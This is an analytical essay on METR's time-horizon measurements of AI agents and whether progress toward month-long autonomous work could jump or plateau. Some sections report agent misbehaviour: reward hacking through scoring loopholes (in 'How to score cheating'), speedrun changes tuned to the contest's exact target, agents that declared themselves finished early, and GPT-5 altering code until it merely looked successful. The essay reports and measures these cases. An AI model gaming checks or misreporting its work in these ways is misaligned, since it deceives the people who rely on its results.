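If agents acquired this ability all at once, METR's chart would show a jump. Self-conditioning suggests one way this could happen. Suppose each mistake leads directly to m others on average. If m is 0.9, one slip eventually produces an average of ten mistakes, counting itself. If m is 0.5, it produces two, and if m is 1 or more, the mistakes can multiply without end. An agent whose m fell from just above 1 to well below it could quickly become much better at long tasks, even if it slipped as often as before.

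Reasoning models made a leap like this on the running-total task, but their arrival only made METR's chart somewhat steeper for a while. A future improvement in error recovery would probably have a similar effect, unless agents now fail most long tasks because they can't recover from errors.

Simple ways of adding error recovery have worked less well. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their total at every turn. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up their context window, and they then failed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped a lot, because old mistakes dropped out of view. That works for a running total, where only the latest figure matters, but in most month-long projects you need to know what you decided in the first week.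 Running the model several times in parallel and taking a majority vote at each turn gave only a small improvement.

### When retries help

Outside checks can help much more, at least in theory. An agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of 16 hours has a 71% chance of completing an eight-hour day of work, but less than a one in a thousand chance of completing a month of 21 such days. Suppose a test at the end of each day always shows whether the work is right, and the agent can attempt each day's work up to four times. If the attempts are independent, the same agent's chance of completing the month's work rises to 86%.

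But METR's data suggest that repeated attempts at a task are far from independent. If one day in ten requires something the agent can never do, its chance of completing the month is at most 11% (0.9²¹), however often it tries. If only one day in a hundred does, the limit is 81%. Success then depends mostly on how rarely the work requires something beyond the agent's abilities.

Starting the whole task again has the same problem. GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of tasks close to its horizon, so even with eight attempts and someone to pick the best, it would have succeeded on only about two thirds. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded on more than 99%. On METR's curve, raising the success rate from one half to two thirds is worth little more than one doubling of the horizon. Someone also has to recognise the successful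 attempt, which is easy for an attacker who only needs to see whether a break-in worked but hard for an employer comparing eight versions of a month's research.

The agreement between runs is also useful, because an agent that has done a task once can probably do it again. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who looked at how long a task can be if the agent has to succeed four times out of four. This horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. It would have been five to nine times shorter if the runs had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task of a given length. A company can therefore find out which jobs its agents can do and rely on them for those.

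Most of these gains would come from how people organise the work, and METR tests models in a fairly simple scaffold. A company that tests each day's output could get a month of work out of agents while their horizon on METR's chart is still a few days, as long as someone can write those tests and the agents can do every part of the job.

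## What months of work demand that a day's work does not

Tests and retries help an agent only with work it can do, so it matters whether a month-long project needs abilities that a day-long task doesn't. The usual candidates are memory, learning on the job, revising goals, working with others, and judgment when feedback is slow or unclear. Agents might lack one of these abilities almost completely, or have some of each and need more.

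Suppose a project succeeds only if the agent meets all five demands, and its chances of meeting each one are independent. An agent that meets four of them 90% of the time and the fifth 10% of the time completes about 7% of projects. Raising the weak ability to 90% brings that to 59%. Another agent meets each demand 60% of the time and completes about 8% of projects. Raising one of its abilities to 90% brings that only to 12%. The two agents start with nearly the same success rate, but a single discovery that improves one ability could produce a jump only in the first.

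### Remembering the first week

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A person who read, wrote and thought the equivalent of 40,000 tokens per working day would get through 840,000 in a month, which would fit into the million-token windows some companies already offered in 2025. But agents get through far more text. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI per day in October 2026, at list prices. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that is 240 million tokens a day, though this total may be split among several agents, and much of it is probably text they reread.

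Agents therefore write notes to files, replace old parts of the record with summaries, and search for details when they need them. This works fairly well in software, because the code, tests and change history preserve much of what earlier agents did. A programmer who takes over from a colleague relies on the same things.

Most of what gets lost is the work that led nowhere. Two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest described earlier, told METR (2026) that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR also had a model estimate how long each improvement took, based on the code and the discussion around it. The model estimated about seven hours for one small change that had taken the contributor 40, much of it spent reading and experimenting. An agent that had only the finished code could easily repeat many of those failed experiments.

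Better notes and longer context windows can gradually reduce this problem. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, the largest models were nearly perfect even after a long record, provided it contained no mistakes. Length alone doesn't seem to make agents fail, so better memory probably wouldn't cause a sudden jump in what they can do.

### Learning on the job

Someone who works on a project for two months gains skills as well as facts. A model's skills are in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these normally stay the same while the model works, so anything it learns during a job exists only as text in its context window or its notes.

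METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests how much this could matter. The contractors were slower, and an agent that starts fresh every morning is always in their position. That doesn't put the agent at a disadvantage on METR's chart, because the human testers are newcomers too, but over three months a person would gradually become more like a maintainer.

Experience doesn't always make people faster, though. One speedrun contributor took about 70 hours to set his first record, mostly because he had to learn the code and the submission process. His last took ten minutes, which he said wasn't representative. But neither he nor the other contributor thought they had become quicker at finding improvements. Their tools and intuitions had improved, but the remaining ideas were harder to find, so they would probably have slowed down if they had learned nothing.

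Agents can learn a lot within a single context window, and they are quickly getting better at it. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark requires an AI to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar, game-like environments by trial and error. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and its successor, Opus 5, scored 30.2% in July 2026. Newer models have since scored much higher. The ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, attributed Opus 5's improvement to better logical reasoning. So one kind of learning improved sharply, apparently without any new way to change a model's weights while it works.

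These games are much shorter than a three-month project, and learning within a context window has other limits. If a hundred copies of an agent work on different parts of a project, each learns only from its own part unless they share notes. A reliable way to update weights during work could remove these limits all at once, so learning on the job is more likely than memory to produce a sudden advance. But such an advance might hardly show on METR's chart, because an agent has little use for what it could learn in two months when every task starts from scratch and takes a day or two.

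### Changing course and working with others

A benchmark task has a fixed goal, but Lee points out that goals in a real workplace may change as people work on a project. You may learn in the third week that what you were asked to build is impossible, or that nobody needs it. An agent has to notice this and then ask what to do instead, or choose a better goal itself.

A programmer in tdko's forum thread compared how two models handled requests that contained a false assumption, such as a request to display information that didn't exist yet. GPT-5 would keep changing the code until the result looked roughly like success, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually stopped and asked. This is one person's experience with models from 2025. The programmer also suspected that stopping to ask, which is what a user wants, would lower a model's score on METR's tasks. If so, developers who train for high scores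 could make their agents worse at long projects.

Companies can work around this weakness by having a person review the goal every few days. This helps only if the agent reports what it has found, and Pu and colleagues' tests in which information was missing suggest that agents vary widely in when they ask questions.

METR's tasks also don't involve working with others. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR acknowledges that having to coordinate or compete would probably make the tasks harder. In March 2025, when agents could already do some hour-long programming tasks, METR wrote that agents couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. Most of an assistant's tasks are short, but they depend on what other people want and on plans that keep changing. Agents have improved at this kind of work too. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing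 most of the communication tasks its researchers gave them.

Agents may need less teamwork than people do. Ten copies of one model with the same notes might do a project that would take ten programmers, with fewer meetings and misunderstandings. The project would still need customers, reviewers and suppliers, and a reviewer who takes a week to reply will delay an agent as much as a human programmer.

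Combining people and agents doesn't always help. METR expects people who use agents wisely to do better than people or agents alone, but one of its earlier studies found that people can do worse with AI than without it. The limited evidence on changing goals and teamwork suggests that agents can handle both to some extent, but not consistently.

### Judgment without an answer key

Judgment is hard to practise when feedback takes months, as it does when you choose a research direction. Even after those months, you may never know what the alternatives would have produced.

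Kinniment and colleagues tested judgment directly for METR's November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America, they asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, but perhaps a design can be competent enough to pass and still not be worth running. The change in ratings looks more like gradual improvement than a complete lack of ability. But it can't give us a doubling time, and Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

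The tests also suggest that weak judgment affects short tasks as well as long ones, since scoring a philosophical argument takes far less than a month. Day-long tasks require judgment too, but METR supplies most of it in advance by setting the goal and the pass mark. In a month-long project, the agent must make more of those decisions itself.

Judgment may also be improving more slowly than coding. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled has the same limitation. It relies on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. AI research requires both coding and judgment. Owen (2026) concludes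 in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet do so, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

### Where more money stops helping

If agents lack something that long projects need, more time and money should help them less and less. METR's July 2026 study of the NanoGPT speedrun shows this pattern. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time needed to train the model to a set performance level on fixed hardware from about 45 minutes to less than two.

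METR had six models start from a March 2026 record with a training time of about 86 seconds. Each had five days and a budget of up to $10,000, which covered running the model and the chips for its experiments. The agents had 32 graphics chips and could score their attempts any number of times. They often reported that they were finished after little effort, so METR's software prompted them to continue.

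To compare them with people, METR asked the two contributors about six of their improvements. These took about 140 hours and sped up training by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. After also considering a model's estimates for other improvements, METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500, so $10,000 of human work would speed up training by about 4%.

None of the agents came close. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. These results produced the expenditure horizons, or break-even budgets, of $0 to $3,300 mentioned earlier. The better agents were good value at small budgets but fell behind as the budget grew.

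METR explains this with a model of apple-picking. If agents can reach only the low apples, they may pick those faster than a person would, but a second agent will find little left to pick. People can keep picking because they can also reach the higher apples. This would explain why you can't match $10,000 of human work by running a $1,000 agent ten times.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the ideas from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and estimated that about 70% were good enough to include. One was a faster way to load the training data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the steps in its own logs. But the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions, largely by varying the same few settings. Some changes exploited the contest's exact target, for example by stopping training as soon as the score reached it, and would have been little use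 elsewhere.

The dollar figures are very uncertain. Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would be only $120 if people could achieve a 1% speedup for $1,000, but $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. METR's set-up was also inefficient, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, though cheaper experiments probably wouldn't have helped the agents find much more. The agents may also have been at a disadvantage because their starting point already included some improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy ones to find.

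Cost alone doesn't explain the problem. Redwood Research found that models cost roughly 3% as much as people on METR's tasks at the limit of the models' 50% horizon. Those tasks have a definite end, whereas an agent in the speedrun always has to find something else worth trying. One of the human contributors told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

Still, the results don't show that agents lack an ability that only a breakthrough could provide. The two models from August 2025 achieved nothing, while the newer ones made real improvements and kept finding more as they spent thousands of dollars. Each doubling of their spending added roughly the same speedup, whereas people's progress grew roughly in proportion to their effort. Newer agents may just be able to find improvements that are slightly harder to reach. The Decoder notes that METR didn't test the models released just before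 or after the study, such as Opus 5, so it isn't clear how far agents have progressed.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Agents have completed much larger projects when the goal was clear. One engineer supervised about 50 agent workflows (organised sequences of agent jobs) that ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. The port came to 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days. A programmer porting 1,000 lines every working day would have needed more than two years.

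A port is an unusually favourable project for agents. The old program defines most of what the new one should do, and engineers can test whether the two behave the same way. Agents can also work on many files at once, which makes a port partly a collection of short tasks, although the files must all work together. So a port shows that agents can complete years' worth of human work, but not that they have a time horizon of years.

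Mathematics may provide an even larger example. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The proof took 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines. The newsletter describes the proof only briefly and does not assess it. If the account is right, AI has contributed to a very long project in which nobody knew the way in advance, which would be evidence that agents have at least some judgment. But we would still not know how much of the direction came from Alpoge. Claude could also use Lean to check right away whether a step was valid, and most research has no such tool.

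In the Princeton researchers' test of open-ended AI research, agents had about half the time the Bun port took. They did the engineering, but reviewers rejected both of the resulting papers. Apparently the agents could build and run experiments but had trouble deciding which ones would answer the question, or what the results meant. Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail. But together with the port, the test suggests that how long a project takes matters less than whether someone can define success in advance.

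A clear test isn't enough, however. OpenAI's agents usually failed at writing code to run finished models, even though programmers can test that code too.

### Splitting three months into days

If you can split 500 hours of work into about 63 one-day pieces and check each piece, an agent that is good at day-long tasks may be able to do all of it. Better models would help, but so would better tools and management. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came from such tools, including programs that run code, check results and organise the agent's work. On this view, agents will become able to do months-long projects one type at a time, without any new discovery.

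For this to work, three conditions have to hold:

- Someone can specify each piece before an agent starts on it.
- Someone can check each piece when the agent finishes it.
- Pieces that pass their own checks also work together.

A port meets all three fairly well, but open-ended research often meets none. You can't specify the second month's experiments until you have the first month's results, there may be no test for whether a direction is promising, and several sound experiments can still add up to a paper that doesn't answer its question.

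Some debugging is also hard to split because a strange result from the second week may explain a failure in the ninth, and an agent that sees only its own day's work won't make the connection. Notes help only if someone realised that the strange result was worth writing down.

The plan is the hardest part to split off. Planning a three-month project might take a person two days, so on METR's scale it is a two-day task. But you may not discover that the plan was bad until the third month. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of making a good plan. If a test could identify a good plan right away, four attempts would take eight days and succeed 76% of the time. If you can't tell until the project is finished, four attempts take a year of work. Agents work faster than people and can try several plans at once, but someone still has to pay for four whole projects and recognise the best one.

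An employer may not mind doing the planning. If planning and putting the pieces together take 5% of a 500-hour project, a person works 25 hours and agents do the other 475. So for some software projects, agents can already do months of work under supervision. To do it alone, they would need much better judgment about what to build, how to divide up the work and when to change the plan.

That makes judgment the ability most likely to be holding back long projects, but the evidence so far suggests it improves gradually. Learning on the job is more likely to improve suddenly, but companies can partly make up for its absence with notes and longer context windows. A jump would require that a single missing ability blocks most long projects and that a discovery supplies nearly all of that ability. An agent that could learn good judgment from its own mistakes during a project might meet both conditions.

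If that happened, METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become a better investment than agents, might no longer exist. At present, the agents' curve eventually falls below the human one because their gains shrink faster as spending rises. If their gains stopped shrinking faster than people's, the curves might never cross. METR notes that if this were true across all of frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions. Agents could also get there without a sudden discovery, with the break-even budget growing from thousands of dollars to millions as they learned to make harder improvements.

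## Could the benchmarks show a break or a plateau?

If agents suddenly learned to handle months-long projects, or stopped improving altogether, METR's chart might take a long time to show the change. The chart can also bend or flatten because of the tasks, the human testers or the scoring, while AI goes on improving at the same pace. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes the claim that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

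### Running out of hard tasks

Lee uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to show how an ordinary benchmark saturates. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. The leading models have improved a great deal since 2024, but they have all scored between 88% and 93%, which would look like a plateau to anyone who looked only at MMLU.

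METR's suite behaves differently when the hard tasks run out. The longest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours. If an agent passed every task in the suite, its results would set no upper limit on its time horizon, because a horizon of 1,000 hours would fit them better than one of 100, and 10,000 hours would fit better still.

Claude Opus 4.6 came so close to this that its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the model's estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. Statistical choices also matter more. The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had raised recent models' horizons the most, and fixing it lowered some of them by up to 20%. The correction also made the trend slightly less steep, although no agent's results had changed.

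METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings.

Marcus objects that Mythos Preview has reached the limit of what the suite can measure only at a 50% success rate, and that the suite can still measure much longer horizons at 80% or 95%. He has a point, since Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes and METR has many tasks around that length. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon will take another nine and a half months to reach 16 hours, so it could still reveal a slowdown until early 2027.

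However, the 50% and 80% horizons both come from a single curve, so better performance on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon, as a METR note from January 2026 explains. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon doubles from 16 hours to 32, and its curve flattens because most of the improvement is on long tasks. If the slope b falls from 0.85 to 0.6, the 80% horizon stays at about 3.1 hours. If b falls to 0.5, the 80% horizon drops to two hours, even if the agent is as good as ever at two-hour tasks. The note suggests a more flexible curve, which METR had not adopted, partly to keep its method easy to understand.

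### How long a bend or a stop would take to show

On the accelerating curve from earlier, each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. After 13.5 months, when steady doublings would reach a working month (166 hours), the accelerating horizon would be 240 hours, about 1.45 times as long. With intervals as wide as Mythos Preview's, you couldn't tell the two apart. The accelerating horizon wouldn't be 6.5 times the steady one, a gap as wide as the full interval, until about month 24. By then it would be more than three working years, and the steady one about half a working year.

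A complete stop would show up sooner, but it would still take many months. Suppose horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months when progress stops. The newest model's interval stays where it is, while the interval expected from the old trend moves up by one doubling every 3.6 months. If both intervals are 2.7 doublings wide, they overlap for 2.7 × 3.6 months, or nearly ten months. If the doubling time were seven months, they would overlap for about 19 months.

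These examples are somewhat too pessimistic, because the intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite. METR calculates them by repeatedly redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts at random, separately for each model. Two models that attempt the same tasks share much of that uncertainty, so we can compare them more precisely than we could from their separate intervals. The trend is also more reliable than any one point on it. In a discussion of *how to game the metr plot*, one participant cited Claude Opus 4.5's interval on the old tasks, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as proof that there wasn't enough data for reliable conclusions. Another replied that many different success curves fit the data and still produce exponential growth in horizons.

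But the shared uncertainty helps only while the suite stays the same and still contains tasks that agents fail. When METR adds harder tasks, it has to retest older models on them to connect the two sets of results. For TH1.1, METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It skipped others because they were far from the frontier or no longer available.

The steeper trend under TH1.1 shows how large a false bend can be. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89. The two fits used slightly different sets of models, but AI progress did not surge between them.

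### When longer tasks aren't much harder

Even a perfect measurement of the horizon could show a break while AI improved at a constant rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get only slightly harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so an agent that can do the two-minute tasks needs to improve only a little to do the 30-minute ones. Its horizon then grows fifteenfold, or almost four doublings, with much less progress than four doublings normally take.

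METR's chart shows no such leap because its method assumes that difficulty rises evenly. Without this assumption, the horizons of several models from the GPT-4 era changed so much that some fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian's method also predicted agents' results on new tasks more accurately than the simpler curve did, on all 12 of the scores they used. The gains came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models.

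They also estimated each model's general ability on these tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and better than their own corrected horizons did. So the smooth line on METR's chart may track rising ability well but convert it into the wrong human times.

This matters for months of work because difficulty may not keep rising evenly once tasks take longer than a day. Suppose that horizons normally double every four months, but the stretch from 40 to 600 hours adds only a quarter of the usual difficulty. Agents would cross it in about four months instead of sixteen, which would look like a break. If instead a single doubling were four times as hard as usual, it would take sixteen months and look like a plateau.

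If agents went from doing a week of work to doing several months of work within a season, the change in what they could do would be real, and it would matter to employers even if the underlying ability had grown steadily. The AI Futures Project expects roughly this kind of leap. But it wouldn't show that AI research had sped up, and you couldn't expect horizons to keep growing at that pace once agents reached harder tasks.

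### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time a human takes on each task as a known number, but it can be quite uncertain. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had to use an expert's estimate instead of timings for 29% of the TH1.1 tasks.

The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times. The analysis, published on 29 November, found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable:

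- Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking people's failed attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%.
- A consistent error in human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Most such errors don't change the trend, because they affect all models alike. If METR's testers all took twice as long as they should, every horizon would double, and the line on the chart would be higher but no steeper. An error of a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, would shift the date of a milestone by about five months if horizons double every four months. It would create a false jump only if it began partway along the line, for example because METR used slower testers for a new set of tasks.

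METR may have had stronger testers on the harder tasks, which would change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this error and has asked METR for the data. From one minute to 16 hours is about ten doublings. Suppose the testers on the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as the testers on the one-minute tasks would have been on them, and the difference built up evenly in between. The true range would then be about eleven doublings. Horizons would have grown about 10% faster than the chart shows, so a doubling time of four months would really be about 3.6 months. That difference is too small to explain a sharp break.

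Errors in the time estimates for only the longest tasks would distort the trend more. If experts guessed twice the true time for the 26 tasks of eight hours or more that METR didn't time, the newest models' horizons would be too long, while older models' horizons would stay the same. The result would be a false jump of up to one doubling among the newest models, which could be mistaken for a real break in the trend.

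### How to score cheating

Agents sometimes get the points for a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a loophole in the scoring program. This is called reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before deciding how to score them.

The choice of how to score cheating used to make little difference. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

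The figures are so far apart partly because METR's curve falls slowly as tasks get longer. With Mythos Preview's slope, horizons of 11, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of about 42%, 78% and 92% on a 16-hour task. Those rates differ a lot, but much less than the horizons do. The suite has so few longer tasks that the results at around 16 hours largely determine the horizon.

None of the three scores is right for every purpose. For an employer, a run in which the agent cheats is a failure, because it produces nothing usable. But the agent might have been able to do the task honestly, and then counting the run as a failure underestimates its ability. Leaving these runs out can overestimate its ability, because an agent that cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard will be judged mostly on the easier ones.

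Cheating could therefore produce a false change in either direction. If newer models cheat more and METR catches them, horizons could level off under strict scoring while ability keeps rising. If reviewers miss the cheating, horizons could jump. METR can detect either false change by closing the loopholes and rerunning the same tasks.

### The price of month-long tests

Longer tasks would fix the saturation, but METR would first have to time people doing them. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to quit their jobs to make time.

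A useful test would need many such tasks. Suppose an agent passes 10 of 20 tasks, each a working month long. Repeated runs of a task mostly agree, so we can treat each task as a single pass or fail. The 95% interval for the agent's true success rate is then about 28% to 72%. With a slope like Mythos Preview's, its 50% horizon could be between a third of a month and three months, a range of 3.2 doublings. That is even wider than Mythos Preview's range.

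METR typically has about four people attempt each task. The table shows what that would cost for month-long tasks at $50 an hour:

| Month-long tasks | Human time | Minimum cost | Width of the interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13,400 hours | $670,000 | 3.2 doublings |
| 80 | 53,400 hours | $2.7 million | 1.5 doublings |

Even the smaller test would take five times as many hours as METR's original study. The costs could also be much higher, because people will fail some of the tasks and $50 an hour is low pay for someone who can do a month of difficult programming alone.

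An AI company could easily afford $2.7 million. OpenAI reports that a researcher at the 90th percentile of its staff used $23,000 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. At that rate, one researcher would use $2.7 million worth in about four months. Finding the people would be harder, since the larger test needs about 27 years of full-time work by skilled programmers. The horizon could also double while METR was hiring and timing them.

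Evaluators can avoid most of the cost by estimating how long tasks take. METR's November update uses estimated human times for the longer tasks, according to Newsroom America. But estimates for long tasks can be far off. The 40-hour change in the NanoGPT speedrun was guessed to take seven hours, which is too low by two and a half doublings.

The Decoder notes that METR's expenditure horizon doesn't depend on passing or failing, so it also avoids the ceiling. But it still requires a reliable figure for what the work would cost if humans did it, which METR doesn't have even for the speedrun.

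### Checking one measure against another

If several measures with different weaknesses change together, AI itself has probably changed. Marcus applies this test to Mythos Preview, pointing out that the model was close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index even though its METR time horizon looked alarming. This suggests that at least some of the apparent jump came from METR's particular tasks or their shortage of hard problems.

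An index can also provide a rough horizon once METR's own tasks run out. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But the relation between index points and task length comes from shorter tasks, so the estimate depends on difficulty continuing to rise evenly, which Nguyen and Fithian say we can't assume.

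Any single measure may also miss the main source of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In that time, the horizon on METR's chart grew about a hundredfold. Perplexity measures only pretraining, and nearly all the progress came from later training, including the shift to reasoning models. Perplexity has since started improving again, though Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

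The chart is also incomplete, and missing points can look like a pause. METR warns that it doesn't test every notable model, and in August 2026 its page still listed no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Companies' internal models are missing too, which is why Zvi Mowshowitz thinks public results hide the acceleration at Anthropic.

The table lists ways in which the chart, or another measure, could mislead people about the pace of AI, and how to find out.

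| Apparent change | Possible cause | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False break: horizons jump when a new task set arrives | The new tasks are easier for their length, or the testers were slower | Run older models on the new tasks |
| False break: one model is far above the trend | Few unsolved tasks remain, so one or two results decide the horizon | Refit the curve with single tasks removed, and compare other benchmarks |
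| False break: one model is far above the trend | Reviewers missed some cheating | Close the loopholes and run the tasks again |
| False break: several models in a row race ahead | Longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder | Plot success rates at fixed task lengths, and estimate difficulty separately from human time |
| False break: only the newest models are too high | Experts overestimated the length of the longest tasks | Time people on a sample of those tasks |
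| False plateau: scores level off near the top | Only faulty questions or tasks remain | Inspect what every model fails, and add harder tasks |
| False plateau: the 80% horizon stalls while the 50% horizon grows | METR fits both with one curve | Look directly at success rates on shorter tasks |
| False plateau: horizons stall while agents cheat more | METR scores cheating as failure | Publish the horizon under each way of scoring |
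| False plateau: no higher points appear | The strongest models are untested or internal | List the missing models, and ask companies for internal results |
| False plateau: a measure of one stage of training stalls | Progress has moved to another stage | Compare it with a test of the finished model |

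## Has the trend already bent?

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow has changed a lot since its first chart:

| Estimate published | Task set | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | TH1.0 | 207 days, for models since 2019 |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | 131 days, for models since 2023 |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | 89 days, for models since 2024 |
| November 2026 | TH1.1 and TH2 | about 3.6 months, or 110 days |

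Horizons grow 3.4-fold a year at the first rate and tenfold at the last. Some of the difference comes from the change in tasks, but even on the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 has been about half the average since 2019. The trend has therefore very probably bent upward, starting around 2024.

The size of the bend is less certain. Starting the line later because recent models did well makes the slope steeper and leaves fewer models to fit it to. The 89-day estimate has both problems.

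It's also unclear whether the trend is still getting steeper. The November doubling time is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January, but this doesn't show that progress slowed, because METR had since added new tasks and fixed the mistake that had raised the newest models' horizons the most. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By METR's November figure, horizons are still growing tenfold a year, so there is no sign yet of that slowdown or of a further acceleration.

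These numbers could still follow a curve like Kokotajlo's. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, three doublings shorten a four-month doubling time only to 2.9 months, and a straight line fitted to all the models would average out that change.

### A working week by September

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models. Its new tasks are longer and more open-ended, and Newsroom America reports that METR estimated how long they take humans. Any error in those estimates therefore affects the newest models' horizons most.

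One of the models is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that it can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months since then, they would have reached about 32 hours by Astra's release, or about 130 hours if they had doubled every two months. A working week of 40 hours is much closer to the first figure. But the interval for Opus 4.5 was more than two doublings wide and the tasks have changed, so a somewhat faster pace would fit too.

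Progress had looked faster in the spring. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee wrote in April that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, and he quoted METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy". If the spring's pace was real, it didn't last, because the rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 40 hours in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about four months each.

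### One bend in the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a similar history. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. It has grown at roughly that rate since. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a gain of about 16 points a year.

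The trend for public models on this index therefore bent once, in 2024, and has been close to a straight line since. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 15 points a year means a doubling every four months, which is close to METR's November figure. The two measures share some weaknesses, since both rely on tasks with checkable answers, but their agreement is reassuring because they use different tasks and methods.

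*AI #195* (Zvi) reports that two new models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, shared the top of the index in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Steady growth on the index may therefore be a poor measure of how fast models are approaching that standard.

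### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Public charts leave out unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, includes some of them. METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to a list quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount, spending on agents and how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. They also interviewed about 15 key staff.

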